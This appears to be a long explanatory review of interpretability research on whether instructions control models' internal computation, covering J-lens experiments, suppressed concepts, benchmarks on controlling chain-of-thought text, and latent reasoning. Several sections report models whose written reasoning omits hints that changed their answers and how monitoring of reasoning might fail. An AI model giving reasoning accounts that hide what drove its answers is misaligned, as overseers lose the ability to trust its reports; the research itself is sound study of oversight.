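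They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even the most severe version barely affected its ability to judge sentiment or grammar, answer multiple-choice questions, pick the odd one out or extract an answer from a passage. Its performance at summarising, translating, writing sonnets, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and answering trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

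They read this as a division between shallow tasks and those that draw on inferred content. But the tasks also differ in a simpler way. The unaffected ones only required the model to choose from a few options or copy from the text, while most of the impaired ones required it to produce something that was not already there. For instance, trivia and multiple-choice questions both test knowledge, but only the trivia scores collapsed. The results may therefore partly reflect how the model has to deliver an answer rather than how much reasoning the answer takes.

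The procedure removes only part of the J-space, although Anthropic describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely". About 25 vectors are typically active, so removing ten and sparing the likely next tokens would leave some of the content in place. The model's performance after this treatment therefore doesn't prove what it could do with no J-space at all.

Removing J-space content hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

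### What the lens misses

More than 90% of the variance in hidden states lies outside the J-space, and researchers know much less about it. For a rough picture, Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions found by sparse autoencoders with the J-lens vectors. At most about 15% of these directions aligned with the J-space, excluding those that only triggered the next word. The rest mainly represented syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. This gives some idea of what the unexplained share contains, but sparse autoencoders divide up hidden states imperfectly.

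The J-lens can also name only concepts that are single tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". The researchers tried to get around this by averaging the hidden states just before a word would appear, over many passages, and using the average as a vector for the whole word. Swapping such vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Unlike the J-lens, this method worked about as well for four-token words as for single-token ones, but it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does.

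Even a perfect list of concepts would leave out how they relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. A list with "violence" and "refuse" could come from a model that is about to refuse or from one that is processing a rule about refusing.

It is also unclear whether the first third of the layers contains nothing that a model could put into words, or whether the J-lens just cannot read it. One experiment suggests that something changes at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way up, it settled close to one country or the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so the change is not an artefact of that method.

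### Outside commentary and replication

The main results come from Anthropic's Claude models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot inspect. But Anthropic released code and the prompts from its experiments, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version of the J-lens for open models.

Nanda provides the most direct outside check in the commentary. He says he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results compelling. The order of the numbers in the arithmetic example particularly impressed him. He is less convinced by some of the finer claims about the J-space, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He also expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and thinks these errors matter more when researchers use it to change hidden states than when they use it only to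 read them.

Li and colleagues had already found part of this with the logit lens. They located the intermediate step of two-step questions in the middle layers, and changed the answers by altering hidden states along the directions they identified. Their results make it less likely that unspoken steps are an artifact of the J-lens.

In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long also discuss the comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. They point out that Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems. Without such systems, it is unclear what making information available to all of them would mean. The commentators accept that J-space content broadly influences later computation,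 which is the part of the comparison that matters for control.

On some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen for his replication, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. For those prompts, the model might have combined several clues in parallel instead of taking one step and then another. The replication left open how common this is. Researchers could settle that by comparing the two swaps at every depth, in several open models, on all 50 of the original questions.

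## Telling a model what to think about

Replacing "spider" with "ant" required access to the model's hidden states, but most people can only give a model instructions. The most direct test of whether instructions control what a model computes is to tell it to think about a concept while it writes something unrelated. The text should be the same whether or not the model complies, so researchers have to look for the concept in the hidden states.

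### Citrus fruits and a crooked painting

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens, which lists the words a hidden state promotes, to the "ook" in "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked highly. Other layers showed "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers, the top word was "edly", the token the model was about to write.

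When they told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lists at "ook" first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and finally "seven". The instruction contained neither number, so the model had worked out the answer without writing out the calculation. It may have done this while copying, or it may have done it while reading the prompt and retrieved the result later.

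In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials of each task on Claude models of different sizes. In the first two tasks, a trial counted as positive if the target reached the top of the list at any layer and any copied token. Almost no trials were positive without an instruction. When the prompt told the model to think about the target, a substantial share were positive, and this share tended to be higher in larger models.

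As in the spider case, a fair test also needs prompts that only mention the target. An appendix adds these and prompts that forbid thinking about the target, with five to eight wordings of each kind of prompt. The results for the first two tasks were as follows.

| Kind of prompt | Example | How often the target came top |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | None | Almost never |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a bare mention |
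| Forbid | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| Mention | The prompt names X and asks for nothing | On most trials |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than a bare mention |

Merely mentioning something therefore produces most of the effect of telling a model to concentrate on it. In the arithmetic task, the mention presumably gave the expression but not its value. If so, the models often worked out the sum without being asked. The "seven" at "ook" is good evidence that a model can calculate silently, but much weaker evidence that it does so because it was told to.

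The ignore prompts are better evidence of control. They also name the target, but in every model the target appeared much less often after them than after a bare mention. The effect of naming a word can therefore depend on what the prompt says about it.

The scoring may also hide some of the difference between telling the model to focus on a concept and only mentioning it. A concept that tops the list once, at one layer and one token, counts as much as one that stays there for the whole sentence. If a mention already puts the concept at the top once on most trials, an instruction to concentrate can't raise the score much, even if it makes the model hold the concept for longer.

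Silent counting was less reliable and depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Some prompts asked directly for a character count, while others asked the model to figure out the column number. Across prompts, the share of top-ranked numbers in Claude Opus 4.5 that matched the true line width ranged from 14% to 56%.

### Forbidding a thought

Gurnee and colleagues compare their result to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than people given no instruction. They also told Sonnet 4.5 and its base version (the model before chat training) not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both versions copied the sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial the forbidden concept was among the lens's top five words at some point.

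The versions differed in which other words appeared. In the chat-trained version, a word beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base version. Neither appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the chat-trained model detects its own failure, because they did not show that the failure caused the words to appear. The prohibition alone might have produced the words, since it sets a task that is notoriously hard for people. One test would be to compare trials by how strong the concept was. If the words reflect actual failure, they should be rarer when the concept stays weak.

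*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a clearer picture of how much a prohibition does, because Lindsey measured how strongly the model represented the concept and not only whether it appeared. He told Claude models to write a sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". For each word he had a concept vector *v* of the kind he used in his test with forced words. He compared *v* with the hidden state *h* at each token of the copied sentence using cosine similarity,

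cos(*h*, *v*) = *h* · *v* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The same calculation with vectors for other, unrelated words gave him a baseline.

He tested nine released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. In all of them, the signal for the word was above the baseline when the prompt told the model to think about the word, and higher than when the prompt told the model not to. In most of them, the signal was also above the baseline after "don't think". It rose sharply at some tokens and was weak at others, with no obvious pattern.

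The gap between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the concept fell back to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the next word. In the Claude 3 models, it stayed above the baseline, as if the model were closer to saying the word. These older models also tended to show a larger gap. This kind of control does not simply improve as models become more capable, although Gurnee and colleagues found the target more often in larger models.

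### Promised rewards

Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive, promising the model a reward if it thought about aquariums. The results were very similar. The promise contains no instruction, so the model has to connect the reward to thinking about aquariums before the promise can affect what the model represents.

An incentive still puts the concept next to a positive or negative word, which might be enough to strengthen or weaken it. Lindsey tested this on Opus 4.1 with prompts that contained similar words but made no request. Some included a statement that aquariums do or don't exist. In others, the user said they do or don't often think about aquariums. In the prompt most similar to the incentive prompt, the model would be rewarded or punished if the user thought about aquariums while the model wrote. The gap between the positive and negative versions of these prompts was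 much smaller or absent.

The last of these prompts is particularly informative because it changes only who has to think, while keeping the reward, the concept and the act of thinking the same. These controls address the concern about positive and negative wording fairly well, at least for one model. They don't show how much of the signal after "think about" comes from mentioning the concept alone. The bare-mention prompts of Gurnee and colleagues address that question.

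Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism. Some attention heads probably attend to the whole prompt fairly indiscriminately, so they carry a little information about "aquariums" to every later position. The model might also mark parts of the text as more or less worth attending to, depending on the instruction or incentive. "Think about" would increase the share of attention weight that goes to the word, and "don't think about" would reduce it, but not to zero. He suspects that models developed this mechanism to handle requests to talk about a topic, in which case it isn't specific to thoughts. No one has yet traced it in a model.

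### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction that puts "Python" on the J-lens list might change the model's whole representation of a piece of code, or only add the name. Gurnee and colleagues say in their main text that such instructions cannot alter the representation outside the J-space, the small part of a hidden state that a few J-lens vectors can express. They report the supporting experiment in an appendix.

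The researchers used four properties of a text, with 24 texts for each: its programming language, the tense of a sentence, the part of speech of a word, and whether a word is in capitals. For programming language, one prompt presented a piece of JavaScript neutrally, another asked the model to imagine that the code was written in Python, and a third presented matching code that really was in Python. The researchers took two measurements at the tokens of the code, from the middle and later layers.

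The first was the strength of "Python" in the J-lens. The second was a probe for the property itself. To make it, they took the average hidden state on real examples with the property, subtracted the average on real examples without it, and removed the J-space component. If *p* is the remaining direction, the score of a hidden state is *h* · *p*, and the effect of an instruction is

*z* = (average score with the instruction − average score without it) / standard deviation without it

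The instruction to imagine the property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. It moved the probe by at most about one standard deviation for any of the four properties, while texts that had the property moved it by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the J-lens list.

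The experiment shows that a name can enter or stay out of the J-space independently of the property it names. It doesn't establish that instructions cannot change anything else. The probe for each property is a single direction taken from real examples, and the model might represent imagined Python along a different direction that is also outside the J-space. It is also unclear whether the probe should have moved, because the code was still JavaScript, and a model that lost track of this while imagining Python would have misread it.

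The increase in the J-lens also needs a control. The instruction to imagine Python contains the word "Python", and the description of this experiment includes no prompt that only mentions the word. Mentioning a word had a strong effect in the copying tasks, so some of the increase probably comes from the mention alone.

The result still gives some support to the worry that the employer's instruction could change how readily the model names an applicant's sex without changing how the model encodes it. These measurements don't show whether that encoding would affect the ranking.

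### Control learned from examples

Researchers can also ask a model to control a direction in its hidden states without naming any concept. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They choose a direction *d* and label example texts by how far the model's hidden states extend along it, *h* · *d*. They put the labelled examples in the prompt, so the model's weights don't change. The model then has to report the label for its hidden states, or shift those states along *d*.

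Li and colleagues found that models could do both to some extent. Success depended on how many examples the prompt contained, how interpretable the direction was, and how much of the variance in the hidden states it explained. Models presumably do best with interpretable directions because they can infer from the examples what to aim for. A direction that explains little variance may be hard to detect or change.

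The directions that models could monitor or control covered a space with far fewer dimensions than the hidden states. This fits the J-lens finding that only a small part of a hidden state is readily available for report, although nobody has shown that the two methods pick out the same part. An instruction may therefore not be able to affect every property the model encodes. For the employer, it matters whether the direction the model uses for an applicant's sex lies inside this limited space.

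Lindsey accepts that these results are evidence of control, but points out another explanation. The prompt tells the model to produce text that resembles the examples with a certain label. A model preparing to write about a subject will have hidden states related to that subject, so the shift along *d* may be a by-product of this preparation. Replacing the model's output with other text doesn't rule this out, because the preparation may still happen. He says his own experiment has a similar weakness, which he tried to reduce by telling the model to write only the sentence.

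### Remembering the task

Suppose a model represents bread more strongly after "think about bread" than after "don't think about bread". In comments on a forum, agastya, a student of computer science and philosophy at Harvard, argues that this difference might not show control over thoughts. The model has to store the user's request, which includes bread in both cases. It may store something like "topic: bread" after the first instruction and "avoid: bread" after the second. These could lie along quite different directions, so a measure built for the first would not detect the second.

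A small example shows how this could mislead. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state represents bread as a topic and the second represents bread as something to avoid. The state is (3, 0) after "think about bread" and (1, 3) after "don't think about bread". A concept vector along the first entry has a cosine similarity of 1 with the first state and about 0.32 with the second, which looks like successful suppression. But the two states have lengths of 3 and about 3.2, so the second contains just as much information related to bread.

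This is a problem for Lindsey's measurements, because he made his concept vectors from states in which the model was about to talk about the word. The same objection could explain why calling a concept "irrelevant" leaves a weaker trace of it than the instruction "do not think about" it. A model has to retain a forbidden concept to represent the rule against it, but it can discard an irrelevant one without breaking any rule.

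Two other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues address the simpler objection that the concept is active because the prompt mentions it. In one, the model read the same passage after each of two questions, neither of which contained the word "adjective". When the model was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. In the other experiment, the user asked the model to think of an item of some kind but not reveal it yet. Across seven such prompts, the item that the chat-trained model later named was already at or near the top of the lens while it read the request.

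These results rule out an echo of the prompt, but the model may still have been storing an answer that its task required. agastya told an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to concentrate on ocean creatures early in a sentence and land animals later. The J-lens showed mostly ocean words at first and more land animals later, with some overlap. If the words had merely leaked from the prompt, both kinds should have appeared throughout. But the trial was informal and had no controls, and agastya notes that a model could keep a record of which topic applies at each point.

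The arithmetic task is harder to explain as a stored request, because "evaluate 3² − 2" doesn't include the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also asked a model to concentrate on two things at once. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. If one was among the top ten words, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% when the researchers took the second from a different prompt. When the second task was a calculation, the concept and the answer shared a token 9% of the time, compared with 29% by the same control. The answer appeared near the top of the lens in 95% of trials when the model only had to calculate, but in 72% when it also had to hold a concept. If the model were only storing the request, there would be no obvious reason for a calculation to displace the concept, so the model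 seems to be doing more than remembering its instructions.

The difference between storing a task and controlling a thought may matter less than it seems, because an instruction still controls computation if it creates an internal record that determines what the model computes. The copying experiments, however, provide no evidence that the concept has any effect. The model copies the sentence correctly whether or not it represents oranges, so it may represent them without using that representation.

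In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped it for "rugby", the model said "rugby", which shows that it was using the concept it held. In a larger test with 14 kinds of item, the swap brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the change from 8 legs to 6, because here the model only had to say the new word.

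Their experiment on avoiding a word gives stronger evidence, and it bears directly on the objection about "avoid: bread". They gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked either which country the sentence described or for a country it did not describe. On 63 items that the model normally handled well in both forms, they removed the J-lens vector for the implied answer at one of two depths:

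- **About 38% to 54% of the way up the stack.** The model could still name France when asked for it, but it gave France about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Suppressing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.
- **About 75% to 92% of the way up.** The model became less likely to say "France" in response to either question.

The same J-lens vector therefore mostly pushed the model towards saying the word in the later layers, but the model needed it in the earlier layers to avoid saying the word. A trace of "spider" after "Do not mention spiders" might likewise be part of how the model follows the instruction, and a deployer who removed it in an early enough layer could make the model more likely to write the word.

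## Control across written reasoning steps

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, sometimes for thousands of words. An instruction can affect the model in two ways as it writes this text. The model attends to the instruction at every new token, and it also reads earlier text that the instruction has already changed. How much the second effect matters depends on what the model carries over from one token to the next.

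### What passes from one token to the next

Each time the software picks a token, the first layer receives that token at the next position, but not the final vector used to choose it. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the vector contains thousands of numbers.

The model also stores the keys and values that every layer computed at earlier positions, and attention can read them at any later position. This store holds far more information than the written tokens, but each layer can read only its own part of it. Layer 41 computes its keys and values from the output of layer 40, so if a result first appears in that output, only layers 41 and above can read it from the store at later positions. Passing the result through a third position doesn't help, because each transfer happens in a layer, and only higher layers can then read the result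 from the store.

A model can send a result back to its first layer only by writing a token. If each step of a calculation takes *k* layers and depends on the result of the previous step, a model with *L* layers can complete at most *L*/*k* steps before it has to write a token.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, needs 20 for each arithmetic step, and has to work out ((3 + 4) × 2 − 5) × 3. In one pass it reaches 7 by layer 20, 14 by layer 40 and 9 by layer 60, with no layers left for the last multiplication. If it then writes "Hmm", the next position can read the 14 from layer 41 onwards, so it can reach 9 again by layer 60 but no further. If it writes "9" instead, the next pass has that number from the first layer and reaches 27 by layer 20.

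Real computations don't divide so neatly, and a model can work on many separate things at once. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the three dependent steps of its sum into a single pass. But longer calculations seem to need written steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared two small open models with and without written reasoning. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 9% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 85% when it wrote out its steps. Its accuracy on arithmetic with several operations rose from less than 1% to 66%. But writing lowered its accuracy from 63% to 53% when it had to pick a film similar to four others, a task that hardly requires a chain of dependent steps.

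If the employer's model assesses an applicant's record in many dependent steps, it has to write out some of that work, where an instruction can shape it and a reader can check it. A learned tendency to favour men might need only one association, so it could affect each written judgment within a single pass without appearing as a step.

### Instructions about the reasoning text

In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning text. Their test suite, CoT-Control, has 14,076 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction to leave something out of the reasoning (such as the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem), add something to the reasoning (such as a given word after every sentence) or change its style (such as using only lowercase letters).

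They ran the suite on 13 models. In the March 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 2.7% of the instructions about its reasoning text and 61.9% of those about its final answer. The ICML abstract gives 5% for instructions like the one about "chromosome", so the 2.7% and 5% figures probably cover different sets of tasks.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across the 13 models. The models understood the instructions and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores by up to 4 percentage points. The researchers also searched automatically for better prompts, but the gains mostly failed to carry over to new kinds of instruction.

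Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better. Harder problems, longer reasoning, and reinforcement learning on problem-solving all lowered the scores. The score of one 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 fell more than tenfold during this kind of training. A plausible reason is that the training rewards correct answers but not following instructions while reasoning. OpenAI also has a policy of not training directly on the reasoning text of its leading models.

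*ReasonIF* (2025), a separate benchmark, found similar results when it tested open models on six kinds of instruction about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Even the best model complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance fell as the problems became harder.

Most of these instructions concern the wording of the reasoning, so a model's failure to obey them doesn't show that instructions can't change its method. A model that reasons in capital letters could be using exactly the same method as one that doesn't. This weakens what looks like the best evidence for the superficial view, which is that the models change what they say in the answer but not the text that leads to it.

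Where the wording and the method do depend on each other, following an instruction about wording can damage the reasoning. Models controlled their reasoning text least when they needed it to get the right answer. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note from the evaluation organisation METR, gives an extreme example in which an open model was told to put "meow" between the words of its reasoning. The original version discussed doing so but never started. A version with extra training followed the instruction, but its text no longer contained any coherent reasoning.

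### Longer texts and later models

Models are hard to compare when their reasoning texts differ in length, because a text counts as compliant only if the model follows the instruction throughout. If a model follows the instruction in 95% of its sentences, each independently, a 10-sentence text will comply 60% of the time and a 100-sentence text only 0.6% of the time. A model can therefore score higher by writing less, even if it controls each sentence no better.

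A long text may also reduce the model's attention to the instruction. If the instruction has a total weight of 10 in some attention head and every other token has a weight of 1, it gets 50% of the attention after 10 other tokens and 1% after 990. Heads can learn to compensate. But *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which tested 15 models, reports that written reasoning can make models worse at following instructions about the answer, and that they attend less to those instructions when they reason first.

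OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) therefore compares reasoning texts of the same length. The table combines its results with figures for whole models. The figures for GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 come from Nishimura-Gasparian, and the last two come from the trade news site Forkast.

| Model | Reasoning texts that complied | Length of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | Not fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | Not fixed |
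| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | Not fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | Unclear |

GPT-5.2 appears much better than GPT-5 by overall score, but it almost never controlled a long reasoning text. Astra's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much it wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no percentages. If the 60.9% figure is right, and Astra's texts were not much shorter than earlier models', weak control over reasoning text was specific to a few generations of models rather than a fixed limit.

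Small amounts of training can also improve models' control over their written reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open models, each on 240 examples of reasoning that obeyed an instruction. He took the instructions from *ReasonIF* and tested the models on CoT-Control, where their average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Only one kind of instruction was nearly the same in both sets, and leaving it out reduced the gain from 5.9 points to 5.0. Because there was so little training, he thinks it more likely brought out an ability the models already had than taught them a new one.

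### A habit at the first word

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) traces many of these failures to how the reasoning begins. Two of the open models studied, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, start almost all their reasoning with "Okay". Without an instruction about the reasoning, "Okay" had a probability of 99.89% in Qwen and 99.52% in OLMo. Instructions such as writing in capitals or in Spanish lowered these figures only to 99.40% and 98.48%, and most of the remaining probability was on "Alright".

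For rules checkable token by token, such as writing in capitals or numbering each sentence, about 98% of the failed texts broke the rule at their first token. The researchers compared the probabilities at that token with and without the instruction. In both models and for all four such rules, the instruction made tokens that obeyed the rule more likely. Even so, the combined probability of those tokens was below 0.25% on average, so readers would hardly ever have seen the effect in the text.

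They then banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token. In Qwen, the two words had a combined probability of 99.84% when the prompt contained an instruction, which left 0.16% for all other tokens. The ban multiplies the probability of each remaining token by 1/0.0016, or about 625, so a token with a probability of 0.05% would rise to about 31%. The models wrote everything after the first token as usual.

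The researchers scored how well each reasoning text obeyed from 0 to 1, which gives credit for partial success, so their scores are not comparable with those from CoT-Control. The averages over eight instructions were:

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Instruction, first words banned | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Instruction and an example, first words banned | 0.49 | 0.37 |

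For writing in capitals, Qwen reached 0.78 in the last condition, although its score was close to zero with the example alone.

The model learned a habit of starting with "Okay", and the ban on that word is a logit bias. The ban and the instruction together changed much of the text that followed, and both were necessary. The instruction had already strengthened the right alternatives inside the model, but "Okay" kept them out of the text until the ban removed it.

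A model might also keep writing in capitals because the text so far is in capitals. Van Deventer and colleagues tested this by forcing the reasoning to open with up to 64 tokens that obeyed the rule, with and without the instruction in the prompt. Forcing a single token often improved compliance considerably. The models complied better when the prompt also included the instruction, so the instruction had an effect beyond that of the pattern in the text.

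Forcing a compliant opening changed little when the model had to avoid a word, presumably because the word can appear at any point. Across twelve models, those that were good at following one instruction to add something or change the style tended to follow the others well too (average rank correlation 0.61). They tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out (average correlation −0.29). Twelve models are too few to establish much, but a single score for "control over reasoning" probably combines at least two abilities.

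### Banned words and the topic of the question

An instruction to avoid a word is more relevant to internal control than an instruction to write in capitals, because a model might drop the word and keep the concept. An informal pilot from 2026 looked for this in 150 CoT-Control questions, each paired with a word central to its topic. Two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS-120B, answered each question under three prompts: one with no mention of the word, one with an instruction to keep it out of the reasoning, and one with an instruction to use it repeatedly.

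The ban mostly failed. Nemotron used the word or a synonym in all 150 reasoning texts, and GPT-OSS did so in all but 14. The first use typically came within the first 2% of the text, perhaps because models often begin by restating the question.

The pilot then measured how close each sentence was to the banned concept. A separate, small text model turned both into vectors, *s* and *f*, and the distance between them was

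1 − cos(*s*, *f*)

after a placeholder had replaced the banned word and its synonyms. The average distance for a reasoning text depended almost entirely on the question. Differences between questions accounted for 92% of the variance in Nemotron and 88% in GPT-OSS, and differences between the three prompts accounted for 0.3% and 0.4%. In the 14 texts that avoided the word, the distance still fell to about 0.78 at the closest sentence, compared with about 0.90 for sentences that had nothing to do with the concept.

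The pilot's measurements don't establish its conclusion that the thought remains when the word disappears, though that may be true. An outside model produced the measurements by processing the finished text, so they don't measure the hidden states of Nemotron or GPT-OSS. Any competent answer to a genetics question will also be close to "chromosome", whether or not the model represents chromosomes while it writes. As a check, the pilot banned irrelevant words and found no such fall in distance, so the measure does respond to the topic, but it can't distinguish a hidden thought from ordinary reasoning about the subject.

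The shares of variance are also easy to misread, because a ban can work on every question and still account for little of the variance. Suppose two questions have average distances of 0.70 and 0.90, and a ban raises both by 0.01. The questions would still account for 99.75% of the variance because they differ so much from each other. Comparing the same question under different prompts gives more useful evidence, and in the pilot those differences centred near zero. At the sentences where a model slipped, the text was slightly closer to the concept under the ban than under the request to use the word. That may be because the model was discussing the ban, for instance by looking for another way to say "chromosome".

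A better test would record the model's own hidden states while it reasons. It would also need questions that the model can solve with or without the banned concept, since a ban can't be expected to remove a concept that every solution requires.

### Causes that the reasoning text leaves out

Even when a model obeys an instruction about its reasoning, the reasoning text may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. They then check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint in the cases where it changed the answer.

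Work from 2023 had already shown that models can follow such hints without acknowledging them, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found the same in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length. For some kinds of hint, their reasoning text acknowledged the influence in as few as 25% of cases. Final answers may reveal even less. In a keyword count from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed.

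The exact acknowledgment rates are unreliable because they depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning texts with two automatic methods, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to a tendency to agree with the user. The paper also found that models in every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

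A model's written reasoning may also mention information that didn't influence its answer. In one test, GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning often referred to facts it had stored about the user and appeared to rely on them, but an automatic grader detected no effect on the answer. OpenAI thinks the effect was often too subtle for the grader to detect, but doesn't rule out that the reasoning sometimes overstated how much the model used those facts.

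All this means the employer could learn less from reasoning text that never mentions the applicant's sex. Sex is arguably more like the hints that models acknowledge least, since it can influence a judgment without any explicit step.

### The hidden states behind a chain of thought

Some reasoning texts also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites 2026 work in which probes on the hidden states could identify the answer early in the text, while the model kept writing as if it were still deciding. Mehrafarin and Konstas examined how often the text and the hidden states favour different answers.

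The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks and had them write out their reasoning. They saved the hidden state at every token of that text in three late layers. Then they asked the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one of the saved states. The correct answer followed from 17% of the saved states in Llama and 28% in Qwen. A probe could tell these successful states from the others on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

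For each question, they averaged the successful states to get *c*⁺ and the unsuccessful ones to get *c*⁻, and formed the direction

*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5 *c*⁻

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along *d*, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
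| Direct answer, turned towards *d* | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, turned towards *c*⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, turned towards the average *d* for the task | 46% | 50% |

With *d*, the models wrote 19 tokens on average, compared with 197 and 245 when they reasoned in full. Of the questions the models had answered wrongly under both kinds of prompt, Llama answered 64% correctly with *d*, and Qwen answered 70%.

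The researchers used the correct answer to decide which states counted as successful, so these figures do not mean that the models already encoded which answer was correct. If some states in the reasoning text for a yes/no question favour "yes" and others favour "no", they supply a direction for either answer, and someone who knows the correct answer can pick the matching direction. The very low accuracy with *c*⁻ fits this explanation, because unsuccessful states would tend to push the model towards a wrong answer. Repeating the procedure with a randomly chosen wrong answer as the target would show how much of the gain comes from the selection.

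The mathematics problems are harder to explain in this way. With *d*, Llama still wrote out calculations rather than only stating a number, but it used about 39 tokens, compared with 179 in its full reasoning, and did about as well as before. We would expect this from the limit on layers. Changing one hidden state could start the right calculation and remove the padding, but the model still had to write down intermediate results.

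Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that an average direction for a whole task did not help, and neither did a simple model trained to predict *d* from the prompt. They could find a question's shortcut only after producing a full chain of thought for it, so their results don't show that a better-worded instruction could have the same effect.

### Reasoning without text

Mehrafarin and Konstas cite three methods that developers have tried for letting models compute longer without writing more. The methods differ in how they deal with the limit on layers.

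- **Leaving out steps.** Deng and colleagues (2024) trained models to do without the written steps, a few at a time. Such a model has to fit the whole calculation into the layers it has.
- **Pause tokens.** Goyal and colleagues (2024) had models process extra tokens without content before answering. These give the model more positions to work in but no more layers, so the 60-layer model above would still not reach 27.
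- **Vectors as input.** Hao and colleagues (2025) fed the model's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. This returns a result to the first layer without any writing, and the result is no longer restricted to 17 bits.

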